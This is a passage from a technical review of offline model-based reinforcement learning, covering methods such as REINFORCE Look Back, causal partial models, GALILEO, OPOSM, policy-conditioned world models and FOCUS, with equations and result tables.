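*Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov et al., 2026) uses replays to train a policy on noisy returns. A *policy gradient* algorithm makes an action more likely if the return that followed was higher than some *baseline*. Suppose good luck adds 10 points to an episode, bad luck subtracts 10, and jumping instead of standing adds 1. The return from jumping in one episode minus the return from standing in another is −19, 1 or 21. Under the same luck, the difference is always 1.

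An existing method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples a group of $m$ independent trajectories from the same state and uses the average return of the others as each one's baseline. Kim and colleagues' method, REINFORCE Look Back (RLB), keeps one real trajectory and replaces the others with replays of it under different actions. For one state, the update is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(G^{(j)} - \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{\ell \neq j} G^{(\ell)}\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a^{(j)} \mid s\big),$$

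where $G^{(1)}$ is the real return, the other $G$s come from replays, and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters.

Kim and colleagues prove that, with exact replays, the update is right on average under any structural model that matches the true transition probabilities. Whether action 1 keeps the coin's face or flips it changes only how much the updates vary. The method therefore avoids the identification problem, because a policy gradient depends on average returns, which are a matter of interventions. They tested this on RiverSwim, a six-state chain with a current, using the Gumbel-max model and three versions of the line model. All four gave almost exactly the correct gradient. Compared with RLOO, variance barely changed for a random policy and fell by about half for a nearly optimal one.

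To make replays, they train a *counterfactual world model*, which receives a recorded transition along with the new state and action. The recorded transition already shows how the environment behaved, so the model's task is closer to editing than to generating. In most of their experiments, they trained it on pairs of transitions that a simulator produced with the same random draw. One of these experiments was a one-step task where the reward depends on how close the action plus random noise comes to a target. At the highest noise level, RLOO's gradient had 45 times the variance of RLB's, whether the replays came from the simulator or the learned model. At the lowest, the two methods had the same variance.

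A log contains no such pairs, so Kim and colleagues trained an ordinary world model on 1,000 recorded episodes of the Chrome browser's dinosaur game. Their model is a *diffusion model*, which turns random noise into an image through a series of small steps. To replay a recorded frame with a different action, they first run the steps backward from that frame, given the recorded action, to recover noise that would have produced it. They then run the steps forward from that noise with the new action. This makes the three-step procedure possible without paired data. If the model is wrong only about the distribution of the noise, the error cancels out between the backward and forward passes, much as in the warehouse calculation.

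The dinosaur must jump over, duck under or ignore obstacles that appear at random. When a new obstacle entered the picture, the replay reproduced it with an average pixel error of 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255, compared with 9.6 for a frame generated from fresh noise. The table shows the means and standard deviations of how policies performed in the real game over fifteen training runs.

| Method | Source of the comparison trajectories | Obstacles hit | Decisions survived |
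|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Real game, new obstacles | 7.3% ± 14.2 | 104 ± 29 |
| RLB | Real game, same obstacles | 3.3% ± 0.4 | 114 ± 8 |
| RLOO | World model, fresh noise | 7.9% ± 14.1 | 98 ± 28 |
| RLB | World model, recovered noise | 3.8% ± 1.2 | 109 ± 19 |

One disastrous run in fifteen would produce the spread in the RLOO rows if the other fourteen did about as well as RLB, so the gain may be mostly in reliability. PPO, a standard algorithm that uses no world model, hit 3.3% of obstacles with a standard deviation of 0.9, matching the best version of RLB.

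The diffusion version less clearly infers a true counterfactual than the Sokoban version does. It follows the three steps, and the obstacles are visible in the recorded frame, so it is fairly clear what to hold fixed. But the recovered noise should contain no information about the action, and a small classifier could identify the recorded action from it 98% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This information seems not to reach the replayed frames, since the classifier predicted the recorded action from them no better than from the preceding frame and the new action alone. The backward pass also makes errors that accumulate. In replays of eight decisions, 9.9% of frames had a missing or invented obstacle at the setting used for training. When a recorded frame doesn't show what another action would have led to, the network's prediction depends on how it happens to map noise to images,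 and the data can't be used to check that mapping.

RLB can also do worse than RLOO if chance mainly determines which action is better. In a test built to show this, its variance was 3.45 times that of RLOO. Kim and colleagues leave hidden factors that persist over time to future work. The larger obstacle for someone with only a log is that, although the world model trains offline, each policy update needs new real episodes from the current policy.

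### Keeping alternative futures apart

*Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) addresses a different problem under a similar name. For example, a robot may push a block behind a screen. Two pushes may leave the visible scene unchanged, although only one moves the block within reach. A model that mainly learns to predict images can then give both futures nearly the same internal representation, so a planner can't choose between them. Zhou and Zhang call this *counterfactual collapse*.

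CLWM summarizes the history in a recurrent network and predicts the futures that would follow from 64 alternative action sequences, each starting from the same point and lasting eight steps. An extra training loss pulls together the codes of futures with the same outcome and pushes apart those with different outcomes. The outcome labels come from the simulator's hidden state, such as the position of the block behind the screen. The loss focuses on hard cases: different actions from the same history, futures that look alike but end differently, and futures whose images the model predicts well but whose predicted values differ. At test time the planner compares 512 action sequences without labels.

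Zhou and Zhang compared CLWM with five other world models on the hidden-block task, a maze whose corridors look alike, and a kitchen task in which early mistakes make later steps impossible. The table gives success rates for the first two tasks and, for the kitchen, the share of failures in which the planner chose a sequence with a high predicted value but a low actual value. The top row shows the strongest of the five alternatives.

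| Model | Hidden block | Maze | Failures from overrated plans, kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC-style | 65.1% | 67.3% | 18.4% |
| CLWM, random contrasts only | 68.1% | 70.6% | 15.4% |
| CLWM, no look-alike futures | 67.5% | 69.1% | 16.8% |
| Full CLWM | 74.6% | 78.9% | 9.7% |

So the choice of contrasts accounts for most of the improvement over the alternative. The comparison still gives CLWM an advantage, because none of the five other models received the outcome labels. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge this and leave for later a fairer test in which a rival model also learns to predict the labels. They also propose measuring how well a model's codes separate different outcomes before using it for planning. This score correlated with success at 0.94 and 0.95 across the five other models, but five is a small sample, and the models differ in many other ways.

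CLWM predicts the effects of interventions, which Zhou and Zhang define as the futures that follow from imposing an action sequence after a given history. They don't claim to recover a structural causal model. The history helps the model infer where the hidden block is now, but CLWM never uses what happened after the recorded action to infer the chance events of that episode. If a gust of wind had moved the block during the recorded push, a replay would keep the gust, whereas CLWM would average over the possible winds. That is enough for planning, since a planner doesn't know the wind in advance either. Labels are harder to get outside a simulator. For real robots, Zhou and Zhang suggest object trackers, touch signals or human labels, but these provide labels only for the action sequence the robot carried out.

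## How can a model be trained so that its answers survive a change of policy?

Replaying a recorded episode doesn't help if the model has learned the wrong effect of an action, so the training has to change. How it should change depends on the cause of the error. The FuzzyBear model was wrong because the demonstrator used information that the model didn't receive, and the ball model was wrong because the recorded forces hardly varied.

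### Recording what the agent meant to do

A partial model is fast because it skips some observations, but it goes wrong when the agent used those observations to choose its actions. Rezende and colleagues keep most of the speed by adding one small variable, $z_t$, between the agent's state and its action. The agent computes $z_t$ from everything it knows, including the type of bear, and then chooses its action from $z_t$ alone. The bear can therefore influence the action only through $z_t$, so a record of $z_t$ is enough for backdoor adjustment. It is usually hard to know which variable has this property, but here the agent's programmers can pick any quantity that the program computes on the way to the action.

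One simple choice is the *intended action*. Many agents decide on an action and then, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, replace it with a random one in order to explore. The decision before this replacement can serve as $z_t$. In the real environment, the agent repeats these steps:

$$z_t \sim m(z_t \mid s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(a_t \mid z_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f_s(s_t, a_t, y_{t+1}).$$

Here $m$ is the agent's rule for forming intentions, and $y_{t+1}$ is the next observation, including the reward. The model has its own internal state $h_t$, which starts from the agent's real state and first action, and it repeats a parallel set of steps:

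$$z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t), \qquad a_t \sim \psi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f_h(h_t, z_t, a_t), \qquad y_{t+1} \sim p(y_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1}).$$

The dream policy is $\psi$, and $f_s$ and $f_h$ are recurrent networks. An ordinary partial model does the same without $z_t$. The *causal partial model* never generates the bear. It predicts what the agent will intend, and that intention is a clue to what the agent has met. Both $p(z_t \mid h_t)$ and $p(y_t \mid h_t)$ come from ordinary fitting to the record, and averaging over them gives the outcome under a new policy:

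$$p_{do(\psi)}(y_{t+1} \mid h_t) = \mathbb{E}_{z_t \sim p(z_t \mid h_t),\; a_t \sim \psi(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)}\big[\,p(y_{t+1} \mid h_{t+1})\,\big].$$

The demonstrator intends to hug 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies, so the model learns that the agent will intend to hug half the time. It also learns that hugging gives an average reward of 0.85 when the agent intended to hug and −0.35 when it intended to run. For a policy that always hugs, the model predicts 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25, which is correct.

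A dream policy can also use $z_t$ to choose actions. The table shows the value each kind of model predicts for the best policy found with it in the forest, ignoring the small effect of exploration on the log.

| Behavior policy in the forest | What it earns | Ordinary partial model | With the intended action as $z_t$ | With the action probabilities as $z_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugs every teddy and no grizzly | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
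| Hugs 90% of teddies, 10% of grizzlies | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.50 |
| Hugs half of each | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hugs 10% of teddies, 90% of grizzlies | −0.175 | 0 | 0.425 | 0.50 |

In the real forest, an agent can earn every value in the last two columns, because it can compute $z_t$ before it acts. Rezende and colleagues confirmed this for the intended action with 500 randomly generated behavior policies. The causal model's value was always achievable and never below what the behavior policy earned. Data from a bad demonstrator are useful too, since the dream policy can do the opposite of what the demonstrator intended.

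The last column shows why the choice of $z_t$ matters. If an agent hugs teddies with probability 0.9 and grizzlies with probability 0.1, those probabilities identify the bear exactly, while its intended action points to the wrong bear one time in ten. If the agent treats both bears alike, its probabilities carry no information about the type of bear. The agent's whole state contains the most information, but the model then has to predict a large vector at every step, and irrelevant details in it make the simulations noisier. The intended action takes only a few values, which suits a planner that has to consider each one. Agents like MuZero already train a network to predict their intended actions, so this choice adds little computation for them. An empty $z_t$ works only if the agent chose its actions without regard to its state.

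The method requires overlap between $z_t$ and the action, so the log must contain every action for every value of $z_t$. With two available actions and the 1% exploration rate used in the planning experiments, an agent takes the action it didn't intend only 0.5% of the time, or about 50 times in 10,000 visits. The recorded action can't serve as $z_t$, because the log would then contain only one action for each value of $z_t$.

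The method also requires a record of the intention $z_t$. A company can log this for its own software agent, and if it stored only the probability of each intention, it can use Bayes' rule to infer the likely intentions from the executed actions. Hospital records contain nothing equivalent for physicians, so the method can't be used on old logs of human decisions.

In the version of FuzzyBear where the agent can stay home, a planner using the causal model made the right choice. A policy trained entirely inside the causal model earned the optimal reward, and the model predicted that reward correctly.

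A harder test used MiniPacman, a small version of the arcade game. All the models learned from data produced by the same pretrained policy, so differences in exploration couldn't affect the comparison. Planning with the ordinary partial model scored visibly lower than planning with the causal model, both with exhaustive search and with a tree search like MuZero's. With the causal model, the tree search found a much better policy than the pretrained one. Exhaustive search still did worse than when the model learned from the search's own play, because it couldn't test its proposed actions in the game.

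In the 3D maze where food appears at random on the left or right, Rezende and colleagues used the action probabilities as $z_t$. The causal model's rollouts correctly ended in food about half the time. When the researchers supplied the probabilities from a real episode with a well-trained agent, rollouts whose actions fitted those probabilities consistently contained food. The probabilities evidently carried the information about where the food was.

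The model can evaluate only policies that choose actions using only the starting state, the earlier actions and $z_t$. Evaluating a policy that responds to something else, such as the bear's size, requires collecting data with that policy and retraining. A model that generates every observation can evaluate any policy, but it requires much more computation.

### Giving rare actions more weight

Adding a variable doesn't help with the ball, because its model already receives everything the controller used. Statisticians usually handle a lopsided choice of actions with *inverse propensity weighting*. The propensity is the probability that the behavior policy gave to the recorded action. Each record's error counts in proportion to how much more often the target policy $\pi$ would have taken that action:

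$$\min_{\hat T}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim \text{log}}\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\; \ell\big(\hat T(\cdot \mid s,a),\, s'\big)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error. If there is no particular target, analysts usually take $\pi$ to be uniform, so that rare actions count as much as common ones. For the ball, the reversed rule gives itself away only in the records where the force strayed from the controller's formula. Weighting makes errors on those records expensive.

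Weighting adds no information to the log. With unlimited data and a network that can represent the true rule, weighting makes no difference, because the true rule has the lowest error for every recorded state and action. It helps when the data or the network is limited and the fit must accept some errors to reduce others. It can't remove the influence of an unrecorded confounder. If the log records a variable like $z_t$, weights based on it can recover the effect of a new policy, but Rezende and colleagues point out that one must then refit the model for each policy.

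Rare actions make the weights unstable. In the log with 50 records of a rare action among 10,000 visits to one state, a uniform target policy over two actions gives those 50 records a weight of 100 each and the other 9,950 about 0.5 each. The 50 records count as much as all the others together. By the usual formula for effective sample size, the 10,000 weighted records are equivalent to about 200 unweighted ones.

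The propensities are estimates. In a one-step medical benchmark, Chen and colleagues estimated them with a bell curve, although the true behavior policy followed a different distribution. In one task with only mild bias, the weighted model had an error of 6.57, compared with 0.38 for an ordinary fit.

In a sequence of decisions, a policy changes which states come up as well as which actions follow. The correct weight is therefore the density ratio $w_\pi(s,a)$, which depends on the policy $\pi$ being evaluated. Weighting toward a uniform policy protects predictions about that policy, which is rarely the one of interest.

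### Training against the worst-case policy

Chen and colleagues therefore ask for a model that does well under the least favorable policy:

$$\min_{\hat T}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim d^b}\big[\, w_\pi(s,a)\, \big(-\log \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\big) \big].$$

With access to the real environment, one could collect a dataset with every candidate policy, find the one on which the model does worst, train on it and repeat. Offline, nobody can collect those datasets, so Chen and colleagues work out what the worst one would look like. Without any restriction, the adversary would put all its weight on the single worst prediction. With a penalty for such concentration, the ideal adversary spreads its visits in proportion to

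$$D_{KL}\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat T(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) + H\big(T(\cdot \mid s,a)\big).$$

The first term measures how wrong the model is for that state and action. The second measures how unpredictable the environment is there, so some of the weight goes to transitions that no model could predict well. The ideal adversary may also be impossible, because it may not be possible to reach some states as often as the formula requires.

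Nobody knows the true $T$, so the algorithm, called GALILEO, estimates the errors with two *discriminators*. These are networks that learn to distinguish recorded data from data that the model generated. One, $D_0$, judges a state, action and next state together. The other, $D_1$, judges only the state and action. The difference

$$A(s,a,s') = \log D_0(s,a,s') - \log D_1(s,a)$$

is high when the next state looks real given the state and action that led to it. Training runs as follows:

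1. Fit a policy that imitates the behavior policy.
2. Let this policy act inside the current model to generate transitions.
3. Train the discriminators on recorded and generated transitions.
4. Update the model with reinforcement learning, treating realistic next states as rewards. At the same time, fit it to the recorded data with the weight $H - A$, which is larger where its predictions look fake or the outcome is noisy.
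5. Return to step 2.

The adversarial policy affects training only implicitly, through the weights, which can make the model fit mainly a handful of unusual records. One of several approximations in the derivation holds only while real and generated data are hard to tell apart. When they are easy to tell apart, GALILEO replaces the weighted fit with an ordinary one. In an ablation, a version with one discriminator did about as well as the version with two.

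The table shows errors in the ball task and its variants, measured over all possible forces. A random disturbance of at most 0.05 altered the controller's force, either at every step or only at some. SCIGAN is an earlier adversarial method for estimating treatment effects.

| Method | Disturbed at every step | At 20% of steps | At 5% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 23.6 | 33.5 | 37.5 |
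| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.0 | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| SCIGAN | 18.6 | 19.3 | 25.7 |
| GALILEO | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.2 |

GALILEO learned the right response from much less variation in the actions than the other methods needed, but it would still need some. If the controller followed its formula exactly, a model with the reversed rule would generate exactly the recorded transitions, and the discriminators could not tell them from the real data. GALILEO's implementation adds a little noise to the imitated policy, which might still make training favor one rule over another, but that preference would come from the implementation rather than the data. The theory assumes that the behavior policy has some chance of taking every action in every state.

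GALILEO's advantage over an ordinary fit was smaller on simulated robots than in the ball task. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, GALILEO's error was 0.037 on the training data and 0.322 on an expert's data, while the ordinary fit's errors were 0.034 and 0.464.

Chen and colleagues then used GALILEO to rank policies from DOPE, a benchmark for off-policy evaluation that supplies policies whose true returns are known. For each of three robots, they ran ten policies that the model had not encountered for 1,000 steps each inside the model. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings averaged 0.44, compared with 0.29 for the next best method, which estimates density ratios without a model. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, these correlations would mean that GALILEO put about 65% of pairs in the right order and the other method 60%. The two averages don't cover the same robots,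 because the benchmark gave no correlations for the rival methods on HalfCheetah, a running robot. On the other two robots, GALILEO averaged 0.51.

Training a new policy inside the model was much harder. Chen and colleagues used a standard algorithm without the usual constraints that keep a policy near the data. With rollouts of 1,000 steps, the normal length for these tasks, no model produced a reasonable policy. They then shortened the task to 10, 20 or 40 steps. The table gives the real returns for 40 steps and the average over all nine combinations of robot and length. A score of 100 means the policy did as well as one trained in the real simulator.

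| Where the policy trained | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 4.6 | 37.5 | −13.2 | 21.1 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 5.9 | 14.5 | −11.3 | 19.7 |
| SCIGAN | 46.2 | 1.0 | −11.4 | 41.8 |
| GALILEO | 53.5 | 61.2 | −14.2 | 51.1 |
| Real simulator | 71.0 | 221.1 | 49.1 | 100 |

GALILEO's average is more than twice that of ordinary fitting. On HalfCheetah, however, every policy trained in a model stood still or ran backward, and GALILEO's policy did slightly worse than the others at 40 steps. Inverse propensity weighting did no better than ordinary fitting, which fits the argument that a uniform target is wrong for policy search.

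The food-delivery platform provided a test outside simulation. GALILEO avoided the reversed response there, predicting in all six cities that larger allowances bring in more delivery workers. Randomized trial data from one city also showed that GALILEO sorted cases sensibly by how much an allowance would help. Chen and colleagues then used the model to plan allowances and split each city into two parts. One part used the new plan, and the other kept the human experts' policy. They compared how the rate at which workers took orders within five minutes changed in each part, relative to ten days of earlier data. Over 14 days, the new plan's advantage was as follows:

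| City | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 1.63 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

If the plan made no difference, all six results would be gains about once in 64 tries. But most of the gains are small, and higher pay in one part of a city could attract workers from the other part, which would make the plan look better than it is. The plan was also compared with human experts, not with a plan from another kind of model, so the result supports using the model but doesn't show how much adversarial training helped.

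### When a skill absorbs luck

GALILEO's failures over 1,000 steps suggest predicting fewer, longer steps. *Learning Temporally Abstract World Models without Online Experimentation* (Freed, Venkatraman et al., 2023) presents OPOSM, a method that models *skills*, which are patterns of behavior lasting several steps, such as walking to the next corner of a maze. OPOSM cuts the log into stretches of 5 to 40 steps and gives each stretch a hidden code $z$ for its skill. It learns a low-level policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ that carries out the skill and a world model $p(s_T \mid s_0, z)$ that directly predicts the state at the end of the stretch. A planner can then choose a sequence of skills.

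The skills in the log are unlabeled, so a third network infers $z$ from each recorded stretch. This network usually takes the whole stretch as input, including how it ended, so $z$ can represent good luck as well as what the agent did.

Freed and colleagues use a one-step game to show how the usual training objective can allow a model that misleads a planner. Action 1 always gives a reward of 10. Action 2 gives 100 with probability 0.1 and −100 otherwise, for an average of −80. Action 3 always gives −100. Suppose the logged actions were chosen at random. The model can code the log by assigning a skill to each action or a skill to each *outcome*. In the second coding, one skill covers only the records in which action 2 gave 100, so it seems to lead to 100 every time. Both codings score the same on the usual training objective, but a planner using the second will choose that skill, expect 100,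 and take action 2, which gives −80 on average.

The mistake treats the environment's chance as part of the agent's decision. A skill can affect the outcome only through the actions it produces, so the inferred code should depend only on how well it explains the actions:

$$p(z \mid s_{0:T-1}, a_{0:T-1}) \;\propto\; p(z \mid s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, z).$$

The formula has no term for the predicted final state. Freed and colleagues alternate between training the inference network to match this formula and using the codes it infers to train the low-level policy, the world model and the prior $p(z \mid s_0)$. In the game, a record of action 2 now gets the same code whether the reward was 100 or −100, so the model learns the true odds of each.

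The same mistake can occur without skills. Yu describes *world-action models*, which generate a likely future and then infer the action that goes with it. Sampling futures as often as they occur in the data imitates the demonstrator. A planner that instead picked the most rewarding future and decoded its action would choose the jackpot and take action 2.

Freed and colleagues compared their method with the usual one on a four-legged robot in a maze and a robot arm in a kitchen. The table shows success rates for the maze and scores for the kitchen.

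| Task | Corrected inference | Usual inference |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 78.3 | 74.4 |
| Large maze | 70.2 | 58.3 |
| Kitchen, partly relevant demonstrations | 65.3 | 21.4 |
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | 47.3 | 2.0 |
| Kitchen, mixed demonstrations | 54.5 | 51.4 |

The differences on the medium maze and the mixed kitchen data are within the margin of error, and the other three are substantial. These simulators are much less random than the game, so the kitchen gains may come partly from something else, such as easier training.

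In the medium and large mazes, planning with skills worked far better than planning single steps with a conventional model, which succeeded 31.2% and 14.4% of the time, respectively. In a simpler maze, both planners reached the goal, but the skill planner, OPOSM, found a plan in 0.05 seconds, while the single-step planner took 3 seconds. On the kitchen dataset with complete demonstrations, the single-step planner did better, scoring 66.7. On the other two kitchen datasets, a skill-based method without a world model beat OPOSM.

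Because OPOSM doesn't train on rewards, it can be given a new goal without retraining. With randomly placed goals, it succeeded 72.6% of the time in the medium maze and 65.1% in the large one. Its planner accounts for only the states where skills begin and end, so it would miss a penalty incurred along the way. Nothing explicitly keeps its plans within the data, though it searches over deviations from the demonstrator's usual skills. The correction also assumes that the recorded state contains everything the demonstrator reacted to. If the demonstrator could sense a danger missing from the recorded state, they would choose different skills when it was present, and the model would still learn a confounded effect.

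### Telling the model which policy it is simulating

A log often comes from many policies, and a model can then learn how its predictions should vary among them. Ruifeng Chen, Xiong-Hui Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable*, give the model a description of the policy as an extra input. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy takes it, but they reason that the extra input helps because a network of limited size can't be accurate everywhere, and different policies visit different states, as a walking robot and a jumping robot do. With the policy as an input, the model can be most accurate in the states that policy visits.

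Explicit descriptions of policies had proved difficult to design. *Value function estimation using conditional diffusion models for control* (2023), which estimates returns without a step-by-step simulator, compared two options. One gives each policy a number, which is compact but requires a meaningful order among the policies. The other describes a policy by the states and actions it produces, which suits offline data. The policy-conditioned model takes the second approach. A recurrent network $q_\phi$ summarizes the trajectory so far as $z_t = q_\phi(\tau_{0:t-1})$, and the training objective is

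$$\min_{\phi,\theta,\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[ -\log \hat T_\psi(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, z_t) \;-\; \lambda \log p_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z_t) \big].$$

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss. The second rewards a summary $z_t$ from which another network, $p_\theta$, can predict the policy's next action, so $z_t$ has to describe the policy. An untried policy has no recorded trajectory, so during a rollout the network that produces $z_t$ summarizes the trajectory imagined so far.

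Ruifeng Chen and colleagues bound the model's average error under a new policy $\pi$, given behavior policies $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$:

$$\text{error}(\pi) \;\le\; \min_i \big[\, \text{error}(\mu_i) + L\, W_1(d^\pi, d^{\mu_i}) - C(\pi, \mu_i) \,\big].$$

$W_1$ measures how far apart the states and actions of the two policies are, and $L$ limits how fast the error can grow with that distance. The term $C$ is the *adaptation gain*, which is how much the error falls when the model receives a description of $\pi$ instead of one of $\mu_i$. An ordinary model has no such gain. The theory doesn't guarantee that $C$ is positive. In measurements on HalfCheetah, $C$ rose as the new policy moved away from a behavior policy, peaked and then fell.

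The policy-conditioned model beat six other methods, including an ordinary model, in tests on DOPE. On three datasets of a learning agent's practice runs, its average normalized error was 0.21, against 0.51 for the ordinary model. An ordinary model with the same kind of recurrent network had an error of 0.37, and the conditioned model had an error of 0.36 when trained without the loss for predicting the policy's actions. Enlarging the ordinary network did not significantly improve it. The benefit therefore comes partly from the recurrent architecture and partly from the description of the policy.

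Another test used the models to choose among 20 snapshots of a policy from late in its training. On a scale where 0 is the average snapshot and 100 the best, choosing with the conditioned model scored 71.7 and choosing with the ordinary model scored 11.5. Taking the last snapshot, which requires no model, scored 30.2, better than choosing with the ordinary model.

These results are hard to compare directly with GALILEO's, because GALILEO was designed for data from one biased policy, while the conditioned model needs data from several. The conditioned model's advantage over an ordinary model grew as the data became more diverse. With a single behavior policy, the description would hardly vary, so the model would have little to learn from it.

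Conditioning on the policy also doesn't solve the FuzzyBear problem. If the log omits the bear, a summary of states and actions can't distinguish a demonstrator who hugs only teddies from one who hugs half of each kind, because both hug half the time. But the average reward for hugging is 1.00 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

*WHALE* (2024) extends behavior conditioning to world models that generate images. *WorldGym* (2025) instead uses a single image-based model to estimate the success rates of different robot policies on different tasks. This is simpler, but the model must be accurate enough in every state those policies reach.

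*Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) made an earlier attempt to train one model that works for many policies. It used a penalty, REx, that discourages a model from fitting some demonstrators' data much better than others'. Policies trained in these models had the highest average return on two thirds of the datasets with several demonstrators. But no setting produced a good policy when rollouts started from states in datasets the model had not trained on.

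Other recent work leaves the model's training objective unchanged and controls the gap between policies. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps the planner's policy close to the policy that collected the data. It shows that the real improvement is at least the estimated improvement minus two penalties, one of which grows with the distance between the policies. *Rollback* (2026) lets the policy move away but keeps refitting the world model to new real transitions. It argues that any learned simulator used to train policies needs this, because an improving policy drifts toward the states that the simulator's data cover least. Someone with only a fixed log can keep the policy close to the data but can't refit the model this way, because that requires new transitions.

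## Does learning which variables cause which make the model generalize better?

A model trained on drives in the rain can learn that switching on the windshield wiper slows the car, because drivers both slow down and use the wiper when it rains. It then wrongly predicts that the car will slow when someone runs the wiper on a dry day to clean the glass. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models*, use this example to argue that a world model should predict each variable only from the variables that cause it.

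The mistake can happen even if the log records the rain. Suppose the wiper's speed follows the rainfall almost exactly. A rule that attributes the whole slowdown to the rain fits the log, but so does a rule that attributes part of it to the wiper, just as several rules fitted the ball's log. Zhu and colleagues work out which rule a linear model learns if its training also favors small weights. The weight on the irrelevant, or *spurious*, variable is

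$$\lambda = \frac{\beta g}{\beta^2 + g^2 + 1 + \frac{\sigma^2_{spu}}{\sigma^2_{cau}}\big(1 + \frac{1}{\beta^2}\big)},$$

where $\beta$ is the true effect of the cause, $g$ is how strongly the spurious variable follows the cause, $\sigma^2_{spu}$ is how much the spurious variable varies on its own, and $\sigma^2_{cau}$ is how much the cause varies. If $\beta$ and $g$ are both 1 and the wiper hardly varies on its own, $\lambda$ is one third. The model then predicts that running the wiper on a dry road slows the car a third as much as the matching rain would. If the wiper varied on its own as much as the rain does, the weight would fall to one fifth.

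A policy trained in such a model could learn to slow the car with the wiper, even if the model's prediction error is small. In another of their examples, a model predicts sunrise perfectly from a rooster's crowing, and a policy rewarded for sunny days makes the rooster crow.

### Testing each pair of variables

FOCUS, the method Zhu and colleagues propose, looks for causes in the log before it trains the model. It runs a *conditional independence test* on each pair of a current variable and a next-step variable, to check whether the current variable still helps predict the next-step one among cases where certain other variables are the same. A low p-value suggests a causal link. Their version of the test works with continuous variables and doesn't assume linear relationships.

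The result depends on which other variables the test holds fixed, or *conditions on*. Three patterns matter:

- In a *fork*, a confounder causes two other variables, as rain causes both the wiper's movement and the slowdown, so the test has to condition on the rain.
- In a *chain*, one variable acts through another, as the brake pedal acts through the pressure in the brakes. Among moments with the same pressure, the pedal seems to have no effect. This is harmless if the pressure is a current variable, because the pressure will pass its own test and give the model the information it needs.
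- In a *collider*, two variables affect a third. Suppose a skid light comes on at the next step if the car is going fast now or if the next stretch of road is icy. Among moments when the light is on, a slow car implies ice, so speed and ice look related although neither affects the other. The test therefore must not condition on the light.

To test whether a current variable causes a next-step variable, FOCUS conditions on all the other current variables and on no other next-step variables. Because the future can't cause the past, one test is enough for each pair, whereas general methods for causal discovery search through many possible sets of variables to condition on. In a toy car task with six state variables and one action, FOCUS needs 42 tests.

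FOCUS then sorts the p-values and looks for a large jump between the pairs with a causal link and the rest. This gives a table $G$ of ones and zeros. A separate network predicts each next-step variable $j$ from the inputs that its column allows:

$$\hat s'_j = f_j\big((s,a) \odot G_{\cdot j}\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies each input by its one or zero. The last step is to train a policy in this model with MOPO, a standard offline algorithm that lowers the predicted reward where the model is uncertain.

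### What the tests miss

The rule works for the wiper only if the log records the rain. Otherwise, the wiper helps predict the slowdown at any given pedal position, so FOCUS keeps it. In FuzzyBear, FOCUS would change nothing. Hugging is a true cause of the reward, so FOCUS would keep it as an input, and a model without the bear as an input would still predict 0.85 for a hug.

A variable that always moves with its cause creates another problem. If the wiper's speed matched the rainfall exactly, neither would add information once we knew the other, so the tests would drop both. Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell had a similar problem in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026). Their simulated robots had twelve distance sensors each, and neighboring sensors often detected the same object. The tests wrongly identified these overlaps as causal links, and random actions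 couldn't correct the error because the sensors overlap whatever the robot does.

### What the theory promises

Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the estimated value of a dream policy $\pi$:

$$\big|V_\pi^{\hat T} - V_\pi^{T}\big| \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi} \;+\; \frac{\gamma R_{\max} S_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\Big[n_s \varepsilon_c + (1+g_{\max})\,\lambda_{\max}\, n_s(n_s+n_a)\,R_{spu}\Big].$$

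Here $R_{\max}$ and $S_{\max}$ are the largest possible reward and state value, $n_s$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of state and action variables, and $\varepsilon_c$ is the error that remains even with the true rule. $R_{spu}$ is the share of input-output pairs that are spurious, and $\lambda_{\max}$ and $g_{\max}$ are the largest values of the quantities in the wiper formula. A perfect mask sets $R_{spu}$ to zero, which removes the last term.

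The mask doesn't affect the first term, which grows with $\varepsilon_\pi$, the largest divergence between the dream policy and the behavior policy in any state. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, this term is about $283\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}\,R_{\max}$, while no policy's value can exceed $10R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore uninformative unless $\varepsilon_\pi$ is below about 0.00125, which is the divergence between choosing one of two actions 50% of the time and choosing it 52.5% of the time. Only dream policies almost identical to the behavior policy meet this condition, and these policies need the least generalization.

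The theory also covers only linear models and assumes that the true causal structure is known. Zhu and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation because FOCUS has to estimate the structure from data.

### A toy car and a pendulum

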